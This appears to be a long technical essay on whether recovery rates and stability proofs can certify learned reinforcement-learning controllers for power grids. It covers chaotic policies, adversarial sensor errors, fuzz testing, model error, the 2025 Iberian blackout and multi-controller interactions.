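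The cart-and-pole task is the more instructive case for grids. Dreamer V3 scored 979 out of a possible 1,000 for balancing the pole, and small changes in the starting state had no lasting effect on its reward. But the pole never came to rest and kept wandering within a small region where the reward was high. This policy would pass a recovery test that only checks whether the pole is nearly upright. The grid studies' usual test, which checks whether every speed deviation is below 0.1 at the end of the run, would likewise pass a controller that kept the grid wandering within that limit. Small wandering may do no harm beyond wearing out equipment. On the walking task, however, shifting the torso by 0.0005 degrees sent the walker on a very different course after 50 steps, with large differences in total reward.

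As a remedy, Young and Pugeault had Dreamer V3 predict three possible futures during training and penalised the spread between them. The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks and rose on the other, swing-up, from 0.015 to 0.024. It became negative only for the point mass. When they added noise to the measurements, the penalised policies did better than the originals on four of six tasks and about as well on the other two.

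In their follow-up, *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault trace the chaos to rewards that constrain only part of the state. The reward for a walking humanoid, for example, covers the height, angle and speed of the torso but not the position of the limbs. They therefore fine-tuned trained policies to track every observed variable of the best of 128 recorded runs. The exponent fell in 11 of 12 cases but stayed positive in all of them. For the running humanoid under SAC, it fell from 0.206 to 0.004. They also warn that the system may converge poorly if it starts far from the conditions of the recorded run. A power grid would start far from those conditions after a large fault.

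None of these tasks involves a power grid, and several involve feet hitting the ground, which makes motion hard to predict under any controller. A well-damped grid may be much more predictable. The explanation could still apply to grids, because a typical frequency-control reward penalises frequency deviation and control effort but does not depend on, for example, the charge left in a battery. No one seems to have published exponents for a learned grid controller yet.

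The recovery rate can remain stable even when the system is chaotic. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, point out that the distribution of outcomes can be much more stable than any single trajectory. The map s → ms(1 − s) is a standard example. For some values of m, two nearby starting points soon separate, but the histogram of visited values settles to the same shape from either. Their proof assumes that a small change in the state shifts the distribution of next states only slightly. Noise usually ensures this, but the assumption fails in a chaotic system that is deterministic and fully observed, as most basin stability simulations are. The rounding experiments on driven pendulums gave some evidence that recovery rates remain stable even so. An operator might then know that 97 per cent of faults end in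 recovery but be unable to predict whether the next one will.

### Attractors nobody designed

Suppose the generator's network also receives the angle, and few training runs went beyond 150 degrees, so training barely constrained its output there. The output might be zero up to 160 degrees, rise steadily to 2 at 200 degrees and stay at 2 for some way beyond. At 180 degrees the line carries nothing and the battery draws 1, equal to the turbine's power, so the machine can rest there. The battery draws more if the machine drifts forward and less if it drifts backward, which returns it to 180 degrees in both cases. A machine that drifts slowly past 150 degrees therefore settles at 180.

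The frequency in this state is normal, so a test that measures only speeds would count it as a recovery. But the generator delivers no power to the grid, and the battery will soon be full.

*A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* offers a way to look for such states. Its authors, Nasir and Zenati, simulate a trained policy from many random starting points and count where the trajectories are after a fixed number of steps. Any peak away from the goal is a possible trap. They then start new runs from each peak p and record the fraction E(p) that still reach the goal. The strength of the traps is

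$$\frac{\sum_p h(p)\,\big(1-E(p)\big)}{h_{\text{goal}}},$$

where h(p) is the height of the peak and h_goal the height of the peak at the goal. The factor 1 − E(p) matters because some peaks are only places that many trajectories pass through. In a maze with a U-shaped trap, the score was 1.23 without this factor and 0.07 with it.

Two ready-made policies, one for a car on a hill and one for a pendulum, scored zero. A policy for landing a spacecraft scored 3.9, meaning the traps together held almost four times as many trajectories as the goal's peak. However, the starting points varied only two of the lander's eight state variables, with all velocities and the tilt set to zero. Traps that a lander reaches only at speed would not appear on this map, and some that do appear may matter little in a normal descent.

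The framework also maps the boundaries between regions, by measuring how strongly the closed loop stretches small gaps over T steps. If σ is the exponent of the largest stretching anywhere in a region, two trajectories that start in the region at a and b end at points Φ(a) and Φ(b) with

$$\|\Phi(b)-\Phi(a)\| \le e^{\sigma T}\,\|b-a\|.$$

For the pendulum, σ was 0.7158 over 20 steps, so the stretching factor could be as large as e^14.3, or about 1.65 million. To keep the final gap below 0.05, the initial gap has to be below about 0.00000003. If this is an angle in radians, it is about two millionths of a degree, far less than any practical sensor error.

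The bound is so small because it applies the worst stretching in the whole region to every pair of trajectories, and because the factor grows exponentially with time. Over 40 steps at the same σ, the permitted gap would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The pendulum itself tolerates far larger gaps, since its trajectories converge on the upright position. The bound is also not fully rigorous, because Nasir and Zenati estimated σ on a grid of points and the true maximum may lie between them. It covers only the effect of a single displacement, not an error that the sensor repeats at every step.

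Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, get a more useful result by splitting the starting region. They approximate the closed loop's trajectories with polynomials, divide the region wherever the approximation is too poor, and bound the outcome in each piece. For a neural controller that steers one spacecraft to another, they needed 35 pieces and judged 92.2 per cent of the starting region safe. This covers the gaps between sampled points, which random simulation leaves unchecked. The method needs a smooth network, which excludes ReLU, and it estimates the polynomials' error by extrapolation. It also assumes that the controller receives the spacecraft's exact position and velocity.

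### False readings on simulated grids

Two studies have tested how false readings affect learned grid controllers. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tests an existing agent that relieves overloaded lines on a 14-bus test grid. The experiments ran 35 episodes in the Grid2Op simulator, each up to 8,064 five-minute steps (four weeks) long. They changed only the readings the agent received and left the grid itself undisturbed.

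Three programs produced the false readings. The first imitates faulty equipment by deleting or distorting random values, each for half an hour on average. The second changes every reading at every step by up to 10 per cent, in the direction that makes the agent's best action look worst. The third is itself a reinforcement learning agent, which learned when to interfere and which readings to change.

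Tjhay and colleagues measured robustness by the total reward, the time until the grid failed, the reward per action, and how many actions changed and by how much. They measured resilience by how long performance declined after a disturbance, how long it took to recover, and the area between the reward curves with and without false readings.

| False readings | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Performance compared with true readings |
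|---|---|---|
| Random, starting at 20% of steps | 6 | About 95% of the survival time |
| Random, starting at every step | 34 | Reward or survival time below 90% |
| Calculated, up to 10% | 2 | Reward and survival time above 90% |
| Learned | 53 | Reward, survival time and reward per action all below 30% |

The learned program changed about one action in 19 but cut survival time by more than 70 per cent. Random errors changed up to about two thirds as many actions and did far less damage, so which actions change, and when, seems to matter more than how many. Part of the difference may come from the size of the errors, because the learned program could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, and the program that made random errors could not. A real control room would probably notice some of these replaced readings.

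In the resilience results, the grid took an average of 1,057 steps, or nearly four days, to return to the state it would otherwise have been in after the learned program interfered, compared with about 290 to 340 steps after random errors. But the area between the reward curves was smaller under the learned program (109 per 1,000 steps) than under one setting of the random errors (146). This is presumably because the measure counts only steps on which the grid is still running, so it leaves out any reward lost after an early blackout. A certificate based on the area alone would therefore rate the most damaging disturbance as moderate.

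In a second study, *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a network to set inverters, capacitors, transformers and batteries once an hour on a 123-bus distribution grid. Voltages had to stay within 5 per cent of normal. With true voltage readings, there were 0.54 violations per step. When the readings were falsified by up to 10 per cent of normal voltage, there were 2.50 under a simple attack and 4.53 under a more refined one. The refined attack used smaller errors on average and reduced the reward less, so judging the attacks by reward would have made the refined one look less dangerous even though it caused more violations.

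Chung and Zhang then retrained the network under the refined attack. The new version had no violations under either attack in 50 simulated days, and it did slightly better than the original with true readings. This is a large improvement, but 50 days without violations are compatible with violations on up to 6 per cent of days, and the test used the same kinds and sizes of attack as the training. A version trained on the simple attack had no violations under that attack but 257 under the refined one, so resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to a stronger one.

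Learned controllers also have difficulty with attacks on the grid itself. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* reports that line-switching agents struggled in its adversarial experiments.

### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

The learned program in the Grid2Op study found failures that random errors hardly ever caused. Whether a deliberate search beats random sampling in general depends on the cost, because a search spends computing time on deciding what to try next. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave random testing and five search methods 12 hours each on three tasks, and repeated every experiment five times. The best search method, MDPFuzz, compares with random testing as follows:

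| Task | Variables the test could change | Crashes found at random | Crashes found by MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 1 | 5,731 | 5,861 |
| Two-legged robot | 15 | 8,026 | 11,945 |
| City driving | 63 | 157 | 291 |

The advantage grows with the number of variables, which is encouraging for grids, where there may be hundreds. But this trend is based on only three tasks, and MDPFuzz's driving result varied widely between repetitions. Some of the other search methods did much worse than random testing. One found only 97 crashes with the robot because it ran only 7,413 tests in the time that random testing ran 444,764.

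A testing method can also find many crashes but few kinds of crash. In the driving task, the crashes found by MDPFuzz fell into two groups of similar behaviour, while those found by random testing fell into about six. Crashes found by different methods mostly began from different initial conditions, so using several methods finds crashes from a wider range of them.

Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if an independently trained policy completed the same scenario. Grid tests could use the same rule. If the line stays open long enough, no controller can save the generator with a battery of a given size, so we learn nothing about a controller by testing it on that fault.

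Other methods use knowledge about where failures are likely. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) used the failures of weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often, to predict where the final version would fail. This cut the time to find failures from days to minutes or hours. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) tries the most difficult tasks first and reports finding failures with less than half the effort of random testing. It also explains that searches guided by reward do poorly on good agents because the reward is high nearly everywhere and gives the search no direction.

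Testers can search for the most likely failure instead of the smallest disturbance that causes one. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances and gets a larger reward for more probable failures. An earlier team used this method to find the most likely mid-air collisions under a prototype collision-avoidance system. Finding the most likely failure may be more useful to a grid operator, since the smallest disturbance that causes a failure can be one that never occurs.

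The number of failures that a search finds does not estimate how often they occur, because the search picked the cases. Importance sampling can correct for this and can take far less computation than plain random sampling. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) needed on average less than one 800th of the computation of plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. They worked with generative sequence models, and nobody knows whether the reduction would be similar for grid controllers. A search that finds no failures also gives no upper bound on the failure rate, whereas the same number of random runs without a failure would give one.

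### Conventional controllers fail too

A grid engineer might object that these criticisms hold conventional control to a lower standard, and would be partly right. Conventional voltage control did not prevent the Iberian blackout, integrators wind up when an actuator reaches its limit, and strong droop control becomes unstable with a delay of 0.16 seconds. Neither Tjhay and colleagues nor Chung and Zhang exposed a conventional controller to the same false readings, so their results do not show that a neural network is more fragile than the rule it would replace. With readings wrong by 10 per cent and limits of 5 per cent, a conventional voltage controller would presumably act wrongly as well.

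Engineers can more easily work out when conventional rules will fail. For droop of strength k, a short calculation gives the longest delay at which small swings still die out. This limit is 0.20 seconds for k = 0.5, 0.16 for k = 1 and 0.11 for k = 2. The same calculation works for a smooth network close to the operating state, with k as its slope there. Further out, the network's slope can change between states, so no single number describes its delay tolerance.

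Retraining can change a neural policy so much that a test of one version provides little evidence about the next. Raising k from 1 to 1.1 shrinks the margin slightly and predictably, but in a chaotic closed loop, a single training update can change the total reward substantially. Young and Pugeault cite a proof that this becomes possible once the exponent exceeds −ln γ, which is only 0.01 for the γ of 0.99 that they used with SAC and TD3. The traps that Nasir and Zenati measured also strengthened and weakened during training. In their simplest maze, trap strength was 0.06 after 50 episodes, 0.20 after 750 and 0.05 after 1,200.

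Conventional controllers can also have unwanted attractors, but these usually come from a part that engineers know to suspect, such as a limiter or an integrator. In the example, the state at 180 degrees came from the neural policy's outputs, which nobody chose.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a controller for line switching and power dispatch that illustrates the advantage of explicit design. The controller searches a restricted set of actions and simulates a short way ahead. It completed 189 of 208 test scenarios in a 2026 competition, and adding learned components brought no detectable benefit. It failed the other 19, so it is hardly safe in any absolute sense, but its developers could state its weaknesses in advance. It can miss actions outside its set, and its simulations ignore unannounced outages. The developers also disclosed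 that one of its tactics works only because of a competition rule, which a neural network could learn to exploit without anyone noticing. Under that rule, an attack in a region is called off if one of the attackable lines there is already disconnected.

Neural networks can be designed to regain some of this clarity. If a controller's output always has the same sign as its input, an error of 0.05 in the measured speed can make it act in the wrong direction only while the true deviation is smaller than 0.05.

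### Tests that would make a recovery rate informative

The simplest improvement is to draw measurement errors and delays at random along with the starting state. The sampling error of a recovery rate doesn't depend on the number of variables, so this takes no more runs than estimating basin stability. Analysts should report the rate separately for each delay and size of error. For strong droop, the rate would be close to 1 with no delay and zero for delays above 0.16 seconds. An average over all delays would hide this threshold.

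Testing with random errors will not find the patterns an attacker would choose, so a search for them is also needed. The search should report the smallest error it found that prevented recovery and the amount of computation it used. As with the smallest fatal disturbance, the size of this error is only an upper limit on what the controller tolerates. A neural network verifier can supply a lower limit by treating the errors as extra inputs and proving that the Lyapunov function decreases for all of them, at least outside a small neighbourhood of the operating state.

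Each run should also record the final value of every variable, not only frequency. The state at 180 degrees then counts as a failure, and runs that end in the same wrong state reveal an attractor. Requiring the system to come to rest, or measuring the exponent near the operating state, would detect the kind of wandering that Dreamer V3 produced with the pole.

The results would be easier to interpret if the learned controller were compared with a conventional one under the same faults, errors and delays, which no grid study described here has done. It would also help to compare the learned controller's results on grid conditions included in the training data with its results on conditions kept out of it. All of these tests have to run on the exact version of the neural network that will be installed, and again after every retraining. For a small grid model, this mostly takes computing time.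 For the Texas model, at about four minutes per run, 10,000 runs would take about 670 processor hours for each new version.

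## Does a certificate obtained on a model hold on the real system?

A proof or a recovery rate applies to a set of equations, and a real grid never follows them exactly. The voltage inside a generator changes while the machine swings. Relays disconnect equipment that stays connected in the model, measurements arrive late, and nobody knows every parameter. The operating point moves during the day, and other automatic controllers react to the certified one.

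One wrong parameter can make a certificate unsafe. With a line capacity of K = 2, the energy proof guarantees that the single generator recovers from speed jumps of up to 1.65. If the real capacity is 1.8, or 10 per cent less, the operating angle is about 34 degrees instead of 30, and the generator loses synchronism after any forward jump above about 1.56. A forward jump of 1.6 would then be wrongly certified as safe.

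### Adding voltage to the model

Most studies of basin stability in grids use the swing equation, in which each machine has only an angle and a speed. Auer, Kleis and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of model detail on power grid resilience measures*, compared it with a fourth-order model that also lets the voltage inside each machine vary. That voltage has two components, E_q and E_d, which follow

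$$T_d E_q' = -E_q + X_d I_d + E_f, \qquad T_q E_d' = -E_d + X_q I_q.$$

E_f is the machine's set voltage, and I_d and I_q are the components of its current. The constants X_d and X_q measure how strongly the current pulls the voltage away from E_f. T_d and T_q, here 8.7 and 0.31 seconds, measure how slowly the voltage responds. If the voltage responds very slowly or the current has almost no effect on it, the model reduces to the swing equation.

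Auer and colleagues disturbed the angle and speed of each node 200 times in a model of the Scandinavian grid and in two synthetic grids. They compared the two models node by node but did not give an overall percentage. In the Scandinavian grid, basin stability hardly changed at most nodes but fell sharply at a few, some of them in central Finland. One of the synthetic grids behaved similarly. In the other, which they chose as an extreme case, basin stability changed at almost every node. With 200 runs the standard error can reach 0.035, so noise could explain small differences between the models but not the large drops.

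Survivability barely changed in any of the three grids. The first swing, which decides most outcomes, ends before the slow voltage component changes much. However, the comparison used limits of 8.7 hertz for Scandinavia and 2.2 hertz for the synthetic grids, while real controls act at about 0.2 hertz.

The drops in basin stability occur because some states that are stable in the swing equation become unstable once the voltage can vary. A disturbed grid may approach such a state, appear to settle there, and then drift away as the voltage slowly departs from its normal value. The departure often came after about 400 time units, or more than a minute. A simulation that stops before then would record the run as a recovery.

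The small-disturbance test does not reveal this. Small swings died out 1.4 to 2 times as fast in the detailed model, which made it look safer than the swing equation. The comparison probably also understates the difference between the models, because Auer and colleagues left out some arrangements of generators and consumers. In these cases, the swing equation had a stable operating state but the search for one in the detailed model failed, so there was no common state to disturb.

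A recovery rate from the swing equation is therefore reasonable for a first screening but a poor basis for a certificate. An analyst can rerun a sample of the disturbances in a more detailed model, much as the microgrid study followed its proof on a linear model with a detailed simulation. However, even the fourth-order model includes only rotating machines and omits inverters, limiters and relays.

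### Proofs that tolerate error

A proof can include the model's error if the analyst can bound it. Suppose the real system follows x′ = f(x) + e, where the size of e is at most ε. Then

$$V' \le \nabla V \cdot f(x) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla V \rVert,$$

and V still falls wherever the right-hand side is negative. For the generator, let the model misjudge the power balance by up to 0.02, or 2 per cent of the turbine's power. With no controller, V′ is at most −0.1w² + 0.02|w|, which is negative only when the speed deviation exceeds 0.2. Below that, an error that happened to change sign with the swing could keep the machine oscillating. With strong droop, u = w, the threshold falls to about 0.018. Damping therefore makes a certificate more tolerant of errors in power, although the same droop controller is less tolerant of delay.

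Errors in parameters are easier to handle, because the analyst can prove recovery for the worst value in a range. If the line parameter K lies anywhere between 1.8 and 2.2, the energy argument guarantees recovery from speed jumps of up to 1.43, compared with 1.65 when K is exactly 2. An uncertainty of 10% in K therefore reduces the largest certified jump by about 13%.

The operating state also depends on the parameters. Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural-Network Controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, deal with this by letting the Lyapunov function move with it. Write θ for the uncertain parameters and x*_θ for the operating state that they produce. The function is

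$$V_\theta(x) = (x - x^*_\theta)^{T} M\,(x - x^*_\theta),$$

with the same matrix M for every θ. Their theorem requires bounds on the slopes of the physical equations over a stated region and for all permitted θ, and a bound L on the slope of the neural controller. If one matrix inequality then has a solution, V_θ falls throughout the region for every θ, and each operating state inside the region is stable. The controller doesn't need to know which θ applies.

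They tested the theorem on a small oscillator that is not a power grid. If z is its displacement, the equation of motion is

$$z'' = -z - (1+\theta_1)(1 - z^2)\,z' - \theta_2 - u.$$

Here θ₁ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and θ₂ between −0.05 and 0.05. With no controller, the operating state is at z = −θ₂, so it moves by up to 0.05 in either direction. The search found that any controller with a slope of at most 1.414 works on a region where z and z′ both stay between about −0.4 and 0.4.

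To check a trained network against this limit, one adds up the absolute weights in each row of a layer, takes the largest sum, and multiplies the largest sums from all the layers. For Talukder and Kumar's five-neuron network, this gives 0.864 × 1.124, or about 0.97, which is below the limit of 1.414. The check takes almost no computation, so engineers could repeat it after every retraining.

The tolerated errors are small. A 10 per cent range may cover an imprecise line parameter, but not the loss of one of two parallel lines, which halves K. The theorem also assumes that the form of the equations is right, that a long enough pause follows each parameter change, and that the controller acts continuously. Real neural policies act at intervals, so they need a stricter slope limit, as Talukder and Kumar point out.

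### How far the operating point can move

Instead of proving recovery for a range of operating points, an engineer can estimate how long the present one will remain safe. Mešter (2026), in *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability*, starts from the critical clearing time, which falls as a grid becomes more heavily loaded. Let λ be the loading, now λ₀ and rising at a rate ρ. At λ* the critical clearing time has dropped to the time that relays need to clear a fault. At λ_SN the operating state itself disappears. The time remaining is approximately

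$$\mathcal{M} \approx \frac{\min(\lambda^*, \lambda_{\mathrm{SN}}) - \lambda_0}{\rho}.$$

Suppose the generator has no controller and its relays need 0.15 seconds to clear a fault. If we ignore damping, the critical clearing time falls to 0.15 seconds when the turbine power P reaches about 1.33, while the operating state lasts until P = 2. If P rises from 1 by 0.02 per second, the generator can no longer survive the fault after about 17 seconds, although without a fault it would keep running for 50 seconds.

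Mešter proves that, for a fixed operating point and a single machine without damping, the margin equals the critical clearing time. With several machines, the energy calculation becomes unreliable. On the 39-bus New England grid, it overestimated the critical clearing time by up to a factor of two. Reducing the grid to one equivalent machine worked better, underestimating the time by 1.8 to 6.0 per cent for the six faults tested.

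In one scenario on the same grid, a check at the starting load alone would have shown no problem, because the critical clearing time was 425 milliseconds, far more than the 100 milliseconds assumed for the relays. It fell to 100 milliseconds once the load had risen by 43 per cent, and then collapsed almost at once. Three other faults reached the 100-millisecond limit at nearly the same load.

The formula assumes that the load changes slowly compared with the swings. Close to the limit, the swings slow down too, and the formula then gives at best an upper bound on the time remaining. Mešter describes this as consistent with a conservative estimate, but overestimating the remaining time is the more dangerous error for an operator.

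Mešter also uses the Iberian blackout to judge how fast an operating point can drift. The grid went from apparently secure to fully separated from the rest of Europe in about 80 seconds. According to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US research institute, the automatic tools that check a grid's security typically run every five or ten minutes, or when something triggers them. A certificate renewed on that schedule could have become invalid without anyone noticing. Mešter's margin would not have helped either, because it concerns machine angles and the limiting factor in Spain was voltage.

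### What the models assumed in Spain

The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. The final trips took seconds, but the grid had been changing for half an hour before them. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, describes a 0.6-hertz oscillation that began at 12:03 and lasted almost five minutes. The operator traced it to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz and suspects a fault in the plant's internal control. Another oscillation followed at 12:19.

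Staff damped both oscillations by connecting more lines and reducing exports. This worked, but it left lines lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. They had also disconnected shunt reactors while the voltage was low. Operators asked for another gas-fired plant to help control voltage, but it could not be ready before 14:00. A certificate for the grid as it stood at noon would not have applied at 12:32.

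According to Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025), the operator had checked the day's schedule in advance, assuming, as on every other day, that all power stations would meet their obligations. Conventional stations were supposed to absorb reactive power as the voltage rose, but the operator found that they absorbed less than required. It also found that renewable plants missed their own, simpler requirement in about 22 per cent of cases.

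The first large trip came at 12:32:57, when a transformer in Granada disconnected 355 megawatts. The voltage on the transmission side was below 418 kilovolts, well within the limit of 435. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer had adjusted to the earlier low voltage and did not readjust quickly enough, leaving the voltage too high only on the plant's side. The trip reduced reactive power absorption, which raised the transmission voltage to 424 kilovolts. Further trips in Badajoz and several other provinces raised it again, until each disconnection was causing the next.

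Spanish rules require plants to withstand 440 kilovolts for at least an hour, only 5 kilovolts above the normal operating limit. Several plants tripped below the required level or too soon. ENTSO-E also found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. The emergency plan worsened the overvoltage by shedding load, the standard remedy for low frequency, because disconnecting consumers also raises the voltage.

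The parties disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica blames power stations that broke the rules, while ENTSO-E points out that the rules for conventional stations did not specify how quickly they had to respond. The energy news outlet Enlit reports that a Spanish government committee assigned much of the responsibility to the operator's planning, but the operator disputes this. EPRI notes that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025, and that voltages had reached the emergency range during the morning. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for EPRI's review. The stations did not behave as the model assumed, and for a certificate that matters more than the reason.

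Red Eléctrica's *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025) simulated the event with the stations' actual behaviour and again with full compliance. With compliance, only the plants that tripped incorrectly were lost, and Spain stayed connected to France, which suggests that the outcome depended heavily on how the stations behaved. Red Eléctrica, as the grid operator, has an interest in this result, but it does indicate that existing simulators can represent such a cascade when given the right inputs.

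Basin stability computed on the swing equation could not have revealed the danger beforehand, because that model holds voltage constant. A survivability calculation with upper voltage limits might have, if it had started from the 12:32 operating point and included the true relay settings, transformer positions and reactive power of each plant. The initial disturbance in that calculation could have been ordinary, such as the loss of one transformer. Red Eléctrica counts about a dozen failures, so treating each later trip as an independent accident would have made the cascade look practically impossible.

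Much of the necessary information was missing. At about 12:22, demand as seen from the transmission grid rose by 845 megawatts, mostly because small generators had stopped. Nearly 700 megawatts of this rise came from installations too small for the operator to observe. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that even the investigators had trouble getting good data from several Spanish companies.

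None of these accounts attributes any part of the blackout to a learned controller. But a neural policy trained on the operator's model would have learned to rely on voltage support that the power stations did not provide. No number of successful simulations would have corrected this, because they would all have assumed the same support.

### Solar plants that stopped after ordinary faults

North American grids have had a similar problem with inverters. On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt line. Relays cleared it normally, but solar plants elsewhere cut their output by nearly 1,200 megawatts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids, found that inverters accounting for about 700 megawatts had tripped because the distorted voltage made them miscalculate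 the frequency as below 57 hertz. The real frequency had stayed close to 60. Inverters accounting for roughly another 450 megawatts had paused because they were set to do so when the voltage fell below 90 per cent of normal.

Planning models generally did not represent the misread frequency, and many also left out the pause, so the simulated plants would have kept running. No recovery measure computed on such a model could have exposed the problem. Laboratory tests that fed a distorted voltage to the actual inverters could have revealed it, because the fault lay in how their software processed the measurement.

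Manufacturers and plant owners changed many settings afterwards, but the problem returned in other forms. A fault near Odessa, Texas, on 4 June 2022 led to the loss of about 1,700 megawatts of solar power, for reasons that differed between plants and inverter makers. These inverters ran conventional software with fixed rules. A neural policy would add another component whose response to a distorted input might be missing from the grid model.

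### Several controllers at once

A certificate for one controller usually treats every other controller as fixed. Suppose two manufacturers each supply the generator with a battery that uses strong droop, u = w, and measures speed with a delay of 0.13 seconds. Each battery passes a stability test alone, because the delay limit for droop of this strength is 0.16 seconds, so each certificate is correct. Neither certificate covers the two batteries together, which act like one controller of strength 2. The delay limit for that strength is 0.11 seconds, so the operating state becomes unstable.

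Some certificates can be combined. If no controller's output decreases as speed rises, the same is true of their sum, so the energy proof covers any number of them. The proof requires each controller to respond instantly and only to the speed of its own machine, and the two batteries do not respond instantly.

Learned controllers that keep training after installation add another difficulty. Suppose controller A learns while B stays fixed, and B is then retrained on a grid that includes A. B's new policy changes the system on which A was certified, even though A has not changed. If both keep learning, neither has a fixed closed loop to test. The simplest remedy is to freeze every policy between scheduled updates and certify the whole group at each update.

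Controllers can also interact by responding to the same signal. Red Eléctrica reports that Spanish solar plants change their output within seconds when market prices change, before the grid's other regulation has responded. Current rules let plants complete such a change in 100 to 120 seconds, and Red Eléctrica recommends extending this to ten minutes. The plants did not need neural networks to move together, since they were all following market schedules. Policies trained on similar data to respond to the same price or frequency might also move together, and sampling disturbances at one node would not reveal it. A better test would be to raise the share of learned controllers in the simulated grid step by step and report the recovery rate at each share.

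### What voids a certificate

A certificate stops being valid when one of its assumptions no longer holds, whether or not the grid is still running normally. The single generator shows how large the effect can be:

| Change | Effect in the example | What the engineer has to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the network | The slope, sign or output far from the operating state may change | The property that the proof used; for a recovery rate, the whole test |
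| Replacing the machine with one of half the inertia | The longest delay that strong droop tolerates falls from 0.16 to 0.10 seconds | Delay limits, critical clearing time and region of attraction |
| Taking one of two equal parallel lines out of service | K falls from 2 to 1, and the region of attraction shrinks to nothing at P = 1 | Recovery in the new layout, before anyone opens the line |
| Resetting a relay | It may disconnect a machine that was about to recover | Every disturbance that could now reach the relay's threshold |
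| Adding or retraining another controller | The combined response may be too strong for the delay | The closed loop with all controllers included |

Some changes do not require a complete new certificate. A proof based on a slope limit still holds after retraining if the new network meets the limit, and a proof for K between 1.8 and 2.2 still holds after any change to the line that keeps K in that range. A sampled recovery rate may not hold after even a small change to the network's weights, because the new network could fail under disturbances that the old runs never tested. The earlier runs remain useful for choosing which disturbances to repeat first.

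If the conditions are stated as ranges, a monitor can also compare them with live measurements and switch to a simpler controller when a condition is violated, provided the simpler controller is certified for the new conditions. This works for line status, loading and delay, which operators can measure, but not for conditions nobody observes, such as the output of household solar panels or a relay setting that differs from the one on file.

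## Do recovery measures suit water, gas, rail and cooling systems?

Basin stability assumes that a system has an operating state and that returning to it is what matters. Both hold for a generator that has to stay in step with a grid. A water tank has no level that physics pulls it towards. If the pumps supply exactly what users draw, the level stays wherever it happens to be, and harm comes only when the tank overflows or runs dry. What matters after a disturbance is how long the tank takes to reach a limit. For any system that stores something, this time is roughly

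$$T = \frac{\text{margin to the limit}}{\text{net imbalance}}.$$

If the pumps stop when a tank holds 40 cubic metres and users draw 5 cubic metres an hour, the tank lasts eight hours. The same formula gives the time the single generator takes to reach its speed limit. When its line opens, the imbalance is 1 and its speed is 0.25 from the limit, so it reaches the limit after 0.25 time units, or 0.045 seconds. The tank leaves about 640,000 times as long to react.

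### Railway power supply

Electric railways are the most similar of these systems to a power grid. A conventional alternating-current railway divides its overhead wire into sections fed by different phases of the public grid, and trains briefly lose power as they pass between sections. A newer design uses power converters at several substations to feed one continuous wire. These substations have to stay synchronized, as generators do. If a short circuit pushes their voltage angles too far apart, large currents flow between them and relays may cut the supply.

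*Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (Liu, Zheng and Lu, 2026) studies systems with three, four and five such substations. Each substation follows a droop rule that lowers its voltage angle when it delivers more power than scheduled. The neural network in this study is the Lyapunov function V, and the controller is conventional droop control, so the result does not certify a neural policy.

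Like the proofs for grid-forming inverters, their method checks V′ on a finite mesh of states. Let h be the largest distance from any state in the region to its nearest mesh point, and K the most that V′ can change per unit of distance. The test requires V′ < −Kh at every mesh point. For any state x with nearest mesh point g, it follows that

$$V'(x) \le V'(g) + K\,\lVert x-g\rVert < -Kh + Kh = 0.$$

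For example, with K = 10 and h = 0.01, V′ has to be below −0.1 at every mesh point so that it cannot reach zero between them.

Liu and colleagues compared this with three established methods. The percentages give the size of the region found, which they estimated by random sampling:

| Substations | Mesh check | Satisfiability solver | Sum-of-squares | Matrix inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 s, 51% | 72 s, 41% | 4 s, 22% | 130 s, 22% |
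| 4 | 295 s, 53% | 3,664 s, 46% | 52 s, 30% | 6,651 s, 24% |
| 5 | 2,361 s, 63% | No result after 13.5 hours | 1,201 s, 48% | 10,928 s, 2% |

The mesh check found the largest region each time. Sum-of-squares was faster, but its result applies to a polynomial approximation of the equations. With each added substation, the mesh check took roughly ten times as long. At that rate, ten substations would take about seven years.

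The argument is valid only if K really is an upper bound, and here it is an estimate. Liu and colleagues calculate it as

$$K = L_V\,(1 + L_f),$$

where L_V is the steepest slope of V and L_f is the most that the system's equations of motion can change per unit of distance. They take L_f from the operating state alone and L_V from the mesh points alone, and either could be larger elsewhere. The formula also lacks a term. V′ is the slope of V times the speed of the system, so it can change quickly where V curves sharply, and nothing in K measures that curvature.

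V′ is zero at the operating state, so if K were a true bound, V′ could not be below −Kh at the nearest mesh point, and that point would fail the test. If every mesh point around the operating state passes, then K is too small. The fairly standard repair is to bound the slopes over the whole region and to check a small neighbourhood of the operating state separately by linear analysis. Without this repair, the regions are unproven estimates.

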